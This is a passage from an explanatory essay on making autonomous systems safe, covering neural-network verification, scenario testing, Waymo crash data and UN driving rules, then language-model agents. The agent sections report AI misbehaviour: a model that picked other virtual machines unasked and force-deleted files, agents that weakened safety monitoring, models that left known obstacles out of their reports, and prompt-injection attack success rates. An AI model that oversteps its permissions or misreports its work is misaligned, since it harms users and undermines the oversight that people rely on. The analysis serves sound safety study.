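| Does it notice when it is leaving? | It keeps its speed in a cloudburst | Tests that take it across each limit or feed it false sensor data |
| Does the envelope match the real world? | It meets a loose horse on the hospital road | Surveys of the route before launch, records of surprises afterwards |

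### A proof about a neural network

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property. The standard example for neural networks is ACAS Xu, which advises a drone which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Engineers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table in under 3 megabytes, but the networks might still give bad advice for inputs between the ones anyone had checked.

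Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the two speeds. It returns a score for each of five pieces of advice (no turn, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) lists ten properties the networks should have. One is that "no turn" must not have the lowest score when the other aircraft is 457 to 549 metres away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and flying almost directly towards the drone, with both travelling faster than 290 metres per second.

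The solver searches for a counterexample and proves the property if none exists. Sampling can't prove it, because the range contains infinitely many cases. Each of the network's 300 hidden units adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. For any fixed choice of which units output zero, the network is a linear formula, and a standard algorithm can determine whether any input breaks the property. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ such choices, which is too many to check one by one.

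Reluplex avoids nearly all of them by working out the range of values each unit can receive. Suppose a unit's input is 0.5*a* − *b*, where *a* lies between 0 and 1 and *b* between 1 and 2. The input is never above −0.5, so the unit always outputs zero and the solver can ignore the case where the output is positive. It considers both cases for a unit only when it has to.

Katz and colleagues proved the head-on property for all 42 networks they tested it on. Another property held for 41 of 45 networks, and the solver ran out of time on the other four. Two properties were false. One required that "no turn" never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, and the solver found counterexamples in 35 networks. The other required that a drone already turning weakly left be advised only to continue or end the turn when the other aircraft is far above or below, and it failed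 on the one network tested. Some of the proofs took more than a day.

Solvers have since become much faster. In VNN-COMP, an annual competition, the best solvers settle nearly all the ACAS Xu questions within about two minutes each. The competition has also included an image classifier with about 138 million weights. But the properties checked for image classifiers are narrow, usually that the label stays the same when every pixel of one picture changes very slightly. Nobody has a formula for all the images that contain a pedestrian, so nobody can state precisely, let alone prove, that a camera network detects every pedestrian. In 2026, this limits verification more than computing time does. The method suits small controllers with a few measured inputs much better than perception.

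Even for a small controller, a proof may establish less than it seems to. At the speeds in the head-on property, the two aircraft would meet in less than a second. The proof shows that the network's advice is sensible at that moment, but not that following it would prevent a collision. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the advice and the resulting flight together. They assumed perfect sensors, a drone that followed advice instantly and an intruder that flew straight, and still found situations that ended in a collision.

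Errors in real sensors widen the gap. If the drone measures a distance as 500 metres when it is really 400, the network behaves as proved for 500 metres. The safety argument for switching to a backup controller has the same weakness.

### Choosing scenarios

A scenario test puts the machine in a specified situation, on a track or in simulation, and checks what it does. Suppose the shuttle's designers list 15 conditions, such as rain, light, road surface, speed and what a nearby pedestrian is doing, and give each one four values. That makes 4¹⁵, or 1,073,741,824, combinations. At one minute per test, one simulator would need about 2,000 years to run them all. Ten thousand simulators would finish in 75 days, which would be impossible on a test track.

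Pairwise testing needs few tests because it only requires every two values of different conditions to occur together at least once. Fifteen conditions with four values each form 105 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, for 1,680 in total. Each test covers 105 of these combinations, and existing software can generate a set of fewer than 40 tests that covers them all.

The case for testing only small combinations of conditions comes from ordinary software. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) found that one condition, or two together, triggered most of the failures they studied, and that none needed more than six. It is less clear that neural networks fail the same way.

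The 15 conditions also form 29,120 combinations of three values. Forty tests can cover at most 18,200 of these, so they miss more than a third. This could matter for the shuttle, whose operational design domain (ODD) permits any two of rain, darkness and a speed above 20 km/h but excludes all three together. A pairwise set of tests could include each of the three pairs without ever combining all three conditions, so designers who didn't already know about that danger might not find it.

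A coverage figure also doesn't distinguish between cases within a single value. The value "pedestrian steps out" includes a person 80 metres ahead and a person 8 metres ahead, and a test at 80 metres is little evidence of how the machine will respond at 8. Full coverage means only that the designers ran the tests, so they still have to report how many the machine failed.

The list of conditions may also be incomplete. At a meeting in May 2026, the group Sentient Futures proposed that new UN rules on automated driving count animals as road users. According to GlobalAutoRegs, some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the meeting put off the decision. The draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as pedestrian and cyclist behaviour.

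Local driving habits are harder to list. The research group WMG proposed a correction to draft guidance on the same rules because an ODD does not define traffic behaviour (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). Two towns with the same roads, weather and speed limits may therefore fit the same ODD, even if drivers in one routinely push into gaps that drivers in the other would leave.

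### When to believe a simulator

Most scenario tests must run in simulation, and their results are useful only if the simulated bus behaves like the real one. The EU's approval regulation for fully automated vehicles, available on EUR-Lex, requires assessors to examine what a simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the vehicle's ODD.

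Accuracy is the easiest of these to measure. Suppose engineers repeat 20 simulated stops on a track and find that the real bus sometimes needs 1.2 metres more to stop than the simulated one. If the simulated bus stops 0.8 metres short of a pedestrian in a later run, the engineers can't count that run as a pass, because the real bus might have hit the person. If the track was dry, the comparison also doesn't measure the simulator's error on snow.

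Engineers need to check the parts of a simulator separately, since it may model the brakes well and the camera badly. Simulated images often leave out the effects of a dirty lens or the glare of a wet road at night. Engineers also need to check how the simulated people behave. If every simulated driver gives way to the bus, the bus can pull out recklessly and still pass the test.

GlobalAutoRegs lists a late amendment to the UN rules, from June 2026, that requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. This is useful because an assessor can compare the stated limitations with the scenarios in which the manufacturer relied on simulation.

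### Miles without a death

A record with no failures still leaves room for a small failure rate. If the true rate is λ per mile, the chance of no failure in *n* miles is e^(−λn). Setting that chance to 5% gives

λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n

If no failures occur, 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure with a probability above 95%. The formula also works when n counts repeated trials. If engineers take the shuttle across its rain limit 300 times and it slows every time, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of such crossings. Fairly few trials are therefore enough to test whether a machine notices that it is leaving its envelope, at least for limits that engineers can reproduce.

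Deaths are much too rare for such a test. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a US death rate for human drivers of about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. The table shows how far a fleet would have to drive to demonstrate a rate below 1.2, treating each death as a separate crash.

| Fatal crashes so far | 95% upper bound on the rate | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 250 million |
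| 1 | 4.7/n | 395 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 525 million |

A safe fleet can easily fail to demonstrate its safety this way. A fleet whose true fatal crash rate was half that of human drivers would have only about a 22% chance of driving 250 million miles without a fatal crash. The calculation also assumes a constant rate, although the company may replace the software many times before the fleet has driven that far. Strictly, the mileage count should restart with each release that changes how the car drives.

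Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It publishes no separate count of fatal crashes and says it has not driven far enough to detect a significant difference in them. The distance alone therefore does not show that its cars cause fewer deaths.

### Driverless crash records

Crashes with injuries are common enough to compare with human drivers' rates. Over those 271.3 million miles, Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, which is 82% lower. Its reported rate of crashes with a serious injury or a death is 95% lower, or about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The human rates cover everyone driving passenger vehicles in the same areas and on the same kinds of road, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most.

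| Crashes with an injury | Expected for human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |

These are the company's own figures, but it bases them on crash reports that US law requires and publishes data that let others repeat the calculation. Waymo researchers described the method in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025, with results for 56.7 million miles.

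The main independent check comes from the insurer-funded IIHS, although it relied on Waymo for mileage data. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read reports of crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas and years. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates, over about 50 million miles, as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often.

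Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, stresses that crash data are much harder to sort through for automated vehicles than for human drivers. Human drivers leave many crashes unreported to the police, so the human rate in the IIHS study is too low, which makes Waymo look worse by comparison. The people who judged whether the driverless crashes were reportable relied on accounts written by the operators, which may favour Waymo. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model apply a similar test to such accounts. In 46% of the crashes for which the operator had named a police agency elsewhere in its report, the model judged the crash not reportable because the written account never mentioned the police.

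Empty cars also complicate injury comparisons, because a robotaxi on its way to a passenger has nobody inside to injure. In the crashes that Jang compared, somebody was injured in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. The share was 44% for driverless cars with someone aboard, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not the car is occupied, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag fired also fell by 82%. This is good evidence against the claim that empty cars explain the whole result, although they probably still lower the injury figures somewhat.

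The result also depends on which human drivers are used for comparison. Waymo's comparison group includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo says nobody has the mileage data needed to calculate a local crash rate for sober drivers alone. Insurance data provide a partial substitute. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), injury claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles were 92% below those for all drivers and 90% below those for drivers of recent models, so the age of the cars seems to explain little of the difference.

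Location matters much more. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the IIHS reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as another exception. Yet in Waymo's own injury figures, San Francisco has the largest reduction of any city, at 90%. The IIHS and Waymo comparisons use different kinds of crash and different periods, so both may be right. Waymo's injury rates in San Francisco and Los Angeles are similar, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles, but the human rates it compares them with are 6.71 and 2.49. The larger reduction in San Francisco therefore comes mostly from the higher human rate there.

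Together, the data are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than the average driver on the city streets where they operate. The data don't cover driving in snow or other companies' cars, and most of those companies publish no mileage. Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car, because police data on human drivers are limited in the same way. The count would therefore leave out injuries to standing bus passengers who fell when a robotaxi made their bus brake hard, if the two vehicles never touched. It would also leave out an ambulance delayed by a stalled car.

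### Safety cases and the UN rules

No single method covers everything, so manufacturers combine the results of several in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The shuttle's top claim might be that it poses no unreasonable risk on the hospital loop. Narrower claims would support it, for example that the shuttle stops for pedestrians, that it slows when rain reaches the set limit, and that the loop contains nothing the shuttle's ODD leaves out. Each claim needs its own evidence, since a thousand successful stops for pedestrians would not support the claim about rain.

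The safety case is central to the automated driving rules that a UN forum approved on 24 June 2026. The rules consist of Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, which have the same technical content but fall under different treaties. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sidley, 2026), a law firm's summary of the January draft, sets out the main duties. A manufacturer must run an audited safety management system that covers the vehicle from development until after its sale. It must also describe the ODD, test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that its simulation tools are credible.

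After release, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles, investigate and report dangerous events, and use what it learns to revise its hazard analysis. The vehicles must also store data about their driving. These requirements are the best way in the rules to check whether an envelope matches the real world. If the shuttle's safety case predicts one stop for heavy rain per thousand trips and the shuttle makes ten, its designers have misjudged the town's weather, even if nobody has been hurt.

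The first version of the rules contains little about failures that affect many cars at once, such as the San Francisco blackout. According to GlobalAutoRegs, in October 2026 the European Commission proposed an emergency recovery plan for such failures and more measurable definitions of the events manufacturers must report.

### When the UN rules take effect

Press reports differ on when the rules will enter into force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives an expected date roughly a month away, while a UN official quoted in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) expected January 2027. The official documents support the January date for Regulation No. 185 and set no such date for the Global Technical Regulation.

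The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July 2026, giving them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the parties object (at least 13 of 62), the regulation will become law and enter into force on the same day, about 30 January 2027. A country may also accept the regulation but decline to apply it from that date. Countries that apply it will recognise each other's approvals, so a manufacturer will not need separate approval in each.

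The parties to the other treaty established the Global Technical Regulation on 24 June 2026 by placing it in a global registry. GlobalAutoRegs lists the EU, China, Japan and the United States among the twelve parties that voted for it. The regulation does not bind manufacturers directly. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party is expected to begin a national process for adopting some or all of it, and must give written notice if it concludes that it cannot. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into its own rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China has already published a mandatory standard, which applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later.

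The official guidance on Regulation No. 185 will probably arrive late. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest date for adopting it, so authorities may have to apply the regulation without final guidance for about two months.

### Who checks the manufacturer's argument

In GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the UN rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on tests with a fixed pass mark. One objection is that the manufacturer chooses the claims, collects the evidence and writes the argument. UN News reports that an automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human, but Sidley notes that the draft set no numerical requirement. One company could therefore compare its cars with all drivers and another with sober drivers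 in new cars, and both could conclude that they met the standard.

Safety cases have failed badly before. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious fire hazards, and that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A manufacturer that has spent years developing a car has a strong incentive to make the same assumption.

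Defenders of the approach reply that a manufacturer can design a car to pass fixed tests, as industry groups said of the US tests for false braking. This is a fair point, since even a billion scenarios would omit any situation their designers hadn't listed. Authorities may also judge the manufacturer's evidence for themselves and demand demonstrations, audits or further tests. Richard Damm, who chairs the UN working party behind the rules, told AFP that the rules are "not a compromise on safety".

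How well this works will depend on the regulator. In the EU, officials must approve a vehicle before its sale and can reject a weak safety case if they have enough specialists to recognise one. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so outsiders might not examine a safety case until after a crash.

Monitoring on the road can reveal that a safety case was wrong from the start, and the FIA calls operational experience the true test of these systems. But the manufacturer supplies the monitoring reports as well as the safety case, and after the 2023 crash in San Francisco, Cruise did not point out to regulators that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Outsiders can check such reports more easily if they also have police records and mileage. Teoh and colleagues warn that reading crash accounts one by one will become unsustainable as fleets grow, and they call for better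 national data on both crashes and miles. Requiring every operator to publish its driverless miles by city and software version would let researchers compare the safety case with the record without having to trust the company that wrote it.

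## Software agents built on language models

In a software agent built on a language model, the model chooses actions, such as running a command or opening a web page, and ordinary software carries them out. The model then reads the result and chooses again, as in a robot's control loop. Engineers can survey the hospital shuttle's route before its first trip, but a software agent may get a new job with different tools every few minutes.

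Software agents also need to act when needed, pause when uncertain and stay within set limits. A coding agent that asks about every file is little help, but it may delete the wrong files if it never asks. Its limits are mostly permissions, spending caps and sandboxes, which are isolated workspaces where its mistakes can't affect anything else. It pauses by asking a question or requesting approval. Its safe state is usually one in which someone can still undo its work.

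| Agent | Limits | Reason to pause | Where it can safely stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes code | One project, in a sandbox with no network access | The tests contradict the written requirements | Changes saved separately from the main version |
| Uses a browser | Listed shops, up to €50 | The only matching item costs €60 | A full basket, not yet paid for |
| Plans for a robot | Movements that the robot's own safety system checks | "The bowl" could mean either of two bowls | Robot still, gripper empty |

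Software agents can usually wait without doing harm, but not always. Suppose an agent that watches a company's servers detects someone using a stolen password at 3 a.m., and the engineer on call doesn't answer. It should suspend the account at once, because the engineer can restore it in the morning but can't undo the theft of data.

### Cleaning up a database

Suppose a shop manager tells an agent to "clean up the customer database and get rid of the old test accounts". The table sorts the steps the agent might take by whether they can be undone and how much harm a mistake would do. The scores are invented, but the scale comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which describes safety tests of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. On that scale, overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7 and leaking a company's entire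 source code scores 10.

| Step | Can someone undo it? | Harm if mistaken | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count accounts that look like tests | Nothing to undo | 0 | Go ahead |
| Try the deletion on a copy in a sandbox | Yes, by discarding the copy | 1 | Go ahead |
| Mark 4,000 live accounts as inactive | Yes, but real customers can't log in meanwhile | 4 | Start with 20 and check them |
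| Email the account holders | No | 5 | Ask first |
| Delete the 4,000 live accounts | Only from saved data | 7 | Ask first, with a list |
| Delete old backups to free space | No | 9 | Leave it to a person |

The order of the steps also matters. The manager can reverse the deletion of the accounts only until the agent deletes the backup, so a check of each command alone could miss the danger. Even a good backup may be a poor remedy, because restoring the whole database from a 2 a.m. backup after a 3 p.m. deletion would erase 13 hours of new orders. The agent should save the 4,000 accounts to a separate file just before deleting them, and test on the copy that it can restore them. Black-box Simplex follows the same principle by storing a safe plan before the machine moves.

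Stopping halfway can also do damage. If the agent deletes a customer's record and then pauses before dealing with that customer's orders, the shop has orders with no customer attached. Databases let a program group such changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. If the agent stops partway through, the database discards the changes already made in that transaction.

Software outside the agent should enforce these rules. The agent's login can let it read the live database but not delete from it. Once the manager approves the list, separate software can permit deletion for ten minutes and only for those 4,000 accounts. That limit holds even if the model misinterprets the job.

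A limit stated only in the conversation is weaker than one enforced by a database permission. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI explains that models have summarised their work during long sessions to save space, and that each summary can leave out details. A summary might omit an instruction such as "Never touch the wholesale accounts". GPT-6 Astra can keep notes instead, which should help, but a database permission works even if the notes are incomplete.

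### What does not carry over from physical machines

Developers of software agents have no agreed list of operating conditions like the one in ISO 34503. They can list the folders and tools an agent may use, but defining "old test accounts" as precisely as a rainfall rate of 2.5 mm an hour is much harder. An agent might mistake a customer's account for a test account because the customer runs a testing laboratory and uses an email address beginning with "test@".

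Software agents also have no simple formula, like the one for the shuttle's stopping distance, for predicting the harm a command will do. The same deletion command may clear a scratch folder or erase a company's records, depending on where the agent runs it. An agent can partly make up for this by trying the command on a copy first, which the shuttle can't do.

Finally, an agent may read an instruction as wider permission than the user meant. A dispatcher who tells the shuttle's software to hurry isn't allowing it to exceed its speed limit. A language model often receives both its task and its limits as text, and an instruction such as "keep going until it's done" may lead it to work around a limit. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol once couldn't find the virtual machines a user had named. It chose three others without asking, shut down the programs running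 on them and force-deleted working files. It stopped only when the user objected, and some unsaved work may have been lost. OpenAI said that prompts stressing persistence can make such behaviour more pronounced. In October 2026, the company reported that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

Newer models seem to overstep less. OpenAI reports that in a simulation using more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

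Text from strangers can also look like an instruction. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides a command in a web page or file, hoping an agent will obey it. Anthropic commissioned a test of 72 such attacks, each tried ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with an automated check switched on, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's check. OpenAI has since updated that check.

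If all 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would put the true success rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. But ten tries at the same attack are not independent, and counting only the 72 different attacks raises the bound to about 4%. Attackers can also keep inventing new attacks, a problem that hazards such as rain and ice don't pose.

### How often coding agents stop to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people use Claude Code. It divides sessions into turns, each of which starts when the agent begins work and ends when the agent finishes, the agent asks a question or the user interrupts. Users with about 10 sessions' experience interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%. The more experienced users also let the agent run without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20%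 for newer users.

Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop checking every step and watch for trouble. This is plausible, but the rise in interruptions could also mean that agents make more mistakes when nobody has approved their steps. Watching is also becoming more demanding. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

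On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), collect diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), get missing credentials or access (12%) and get approval (11%).

This suggests that the agent can detect some of its own uncertainty, but Anthropic points out that it may still ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments. It may also fail to ask useful questions. Anthropic found that in 32% of interruptions, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and the agent could probably have asked for some of that information.

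Unlike usage records, a benchmark can show which questions an agent needed to ask, if its designers remove an essential detail from half the tasks. Suppose an agent asks a question on 80 of 100 incomplete tasks and on 10 of 100 complete ones. It has missed 20 necessary questions and asked 10 unnecessary ones. If the benchmark scored only the incomplete tasks, an agent that asked a question on every task would get the top score.

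A designer can also reduce how often an agent asks for approval by having it ask mainly before irreversible actions. Anthropic sampled almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions would need approval for about four of them. However, Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic could see only part of each customer's system.

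### How people answer approval prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to carry out a single action. Most of those actions are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention.

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

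The published counts also show what each check added to the other.

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, just six more than the classifier alone. However, the testers worked in a practice environment, and developers might take more care with their own files. The experiment also doesn't show how many safe commands the classifier would block.

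Cursor, which makes a coding tool with a similar check, says that in everyday use its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it examines and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. When an action is blocked, the agent can often find a safer method without involving the user. These figures don't show how many blocks were mistaken.

Anthropic made its classifier the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action. The most doubtful sessions are therefore left to human users, though people did worse than the classifier in the experiment. A user who has seen few prompts that day may be more alert, but even early in a session the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes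 to live systems themselves.

An agent in a sandbox needs fewer approval prompts because the sandbox limits what a mistake can damage, but someone has to configure it for each new capability. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had instead reduced the prompts by writing rules that let some commands run without approval. Many of those rules permitted a programming language such as Python, which in practice lets the agent run almost anything. As with the insulin pumps, frequent interruptions led users to give up some protection.

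Several agents can also overload one person, as the stalled robotaxis overloaded their assistants. If each prompt takes 30 seconds to answer, ten agents that each send one every five minutes would take up all of one person's time.

People seem to look more closely at plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents. Some users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they noticed a danger. Still, the shop manager is more likely to find a real customer in one list of 4,000 accounts, with the doubtful ones at the top, than in 4,000 separate prompts.

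### Obstacles missing from an agent's report

People can also supervise an agent by reading its report afterwards, provided the report mentions what went wrong. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which it released in November 2026, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work (relayed in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, this happened in two tests, with obstacles such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent.

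Suppose the shop keeps a list of wholesale customers that the agent must not delete, but the file is missing. If the agent deletes accounts anyway and reports only that it removed 4,000 test accounts, the manager has no reason to check for missing wholesalers. The added instructions are a sensible remedy, but another product that uses the same models without those instructions may still have the problem. The software that runs the agent's commands could also list every failed command in the report, regardless of what the model writes.

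### Checking a search drone's plans

A plan can respect every permission and still be a bad plan. A drone may stay in its permitted airspace while searching the wrong side of a river. Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations*, propose a check for such mistakes. A cognition envelope is an outside check on whether a model's decision fits the evidence and justifies the resources it would use. They write it as

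E = ⟨d, e, M, s, G⟩

Here *d* is the proposed decision and *e* is the evidence. A separate model *M* evaluates the decision and returns the result *s* = M(d, e). The rule *G* uses *s* to allow the decision, stop it or refer it to a person.

In one system, a drone searching for a missing person photographs a possible clue, such as a pair of red mittens. A language model describes the clue, judges whether it is relevant and proposes areas to search next. A conventional program with no language model then checks the proposal against a probability map.

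The program divides the land into small cells and gives each cell two numbers. One reflects whether the person could have walked there from their last known position in the time available, allowing for slopes and rivers. The other reflects how strongly lost people tend to follow nearby features such as trails and shorelines. The program multiplies the two numbers, averages the results over the unsearched cells in each area, and scales the averages so they add up to 1.

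The gate uses an area's rank, from 1 for the most likely to 0 for the least, and the ratio of its score to the highest score. It approves an area only if both are high enough. Otherwise, it refers the area to a person if at least one passes a lower threshold. Suppose four areas score 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. With invented thresholds of 0.6 for rank and 0.5 for ratio, the gate approves the second area, which has a rank of 0.67 and a ratio of 0.6. If the lower thresholds are 0.3 and 0.2, the gate refers the third area (0.33 and 0.3) to a person and rejects the fourth (0 and 0.1).

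The researchers wrote ten search missions, five of them based on news reports of real searches, and varied the clues, weather and time since the last sighting. The table gives the results when the map did not yet take the new clue into account.

| Location of the clue | Approved | Sent to a person | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to be in the current search region (240 tests) | 53% | 43% | 5% |
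| More remote (120 tests) | 26% | 30% | 44% |

When the program first updated its map with the clue, it approved more plans in both groups. This makes sense because a child's mittens far from the trail are evidence that the child got that far. But the update depends on the language model's judgement that the clue is relevant. If the model mistakes another child's mittens for the missing girl's, the map will shift towards the wrong area and the gate may approve the plan. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues warn that sharing evidence between the model and its checker can introduce this kind of bias.

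In the tests, the model dismissed all ten irrelevant clues and missed only three of 50 relevant ones. But ten dismissals are too few to be reassuring, because a model that wrongly accepted a quarter of irrelevant clues would still have about a 6% chance of dismissing all ten.

The experiment shows that the gate is stricter about remote clues, but it does not show that the gate's decisions would find people sooner. It used written scenarios, not flights, and did not compare the gate with a language model that checks its own plans. Checking took from about 3 seconds for a region of 1 square kilometre to a minute for one of 66 square kilometres. That is fast enough for choosing where to search next, but too slow for avoiding obstacles such as trees.

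### Certified levels of autonomy

A person who uses an agent from another company may not know when the agent will ask for permission. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, proposes five levels, each named after the user's role.

| Level | User's role | In the database example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The manager does the work and asks for help with particular steps |
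| 2 | Collaborator | The manager and the agent divide the work |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, and asks which accounts count as tests |
| 4 | Approver | The agent decides, and asks only for approval of the deletion or when stuck |
| 5 | Observer | The manager can only watch or switch the agent off |

The essay treats autonomy as a design choice separate from ability, since a developer can require even a very capable agent to ask before each action. It proposes that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with given tools in a given environment. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", modelled on a safety case, arguing that the agent never acts above that level. The outside body would then run its own tests.

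One difficulty is that agents change quickly. A new tool or environment can invalidate the certificate, so the developer would have to renew it. The essay suggests a faster review for minor updates, but a small change can matter a great deal. For example, one line in a settings file might give the shop's agent permission to delete live accounts.

Users can also change the level themselves. In Claude Code, they can use a keyboard shortcut to switch between approving each action and letting the agent run. A certificate would therefore have to cover the least restrictive setting or require that users cannot select it. Even at level 4, a manager who approves everything without reading it gives the agent almost as much freedom as it would have at level 5. The essay leaves open how to prevent this and how an agent can reliably recognise which actions need approval.

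The proposed test measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, which may differ from how much it does without permission. Assessors would first run the agent without help, then add human involvement until it reached a set success rate, and assign an autonomy level based on the amount of help. A reckless agent that rarely asks permission and often fails would need a lot of help to pass, so it could get a low autonomy rating. Assessors could correct for this by including tasks with dangerous steps and counting how often the agent takes them without approval.

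An agent's autonomy level also doesn't show how much damage it can do. The essay gives the example of an agent that runs unsupervised all day but can use only a calculator. It is highly autonomous but much less dangerous than a level 4 agent that can delete a shop's records after one careless click. A certificate reading "cannot delete live accounts without approval" would be more useful to the shop manager than one reading "level 4".
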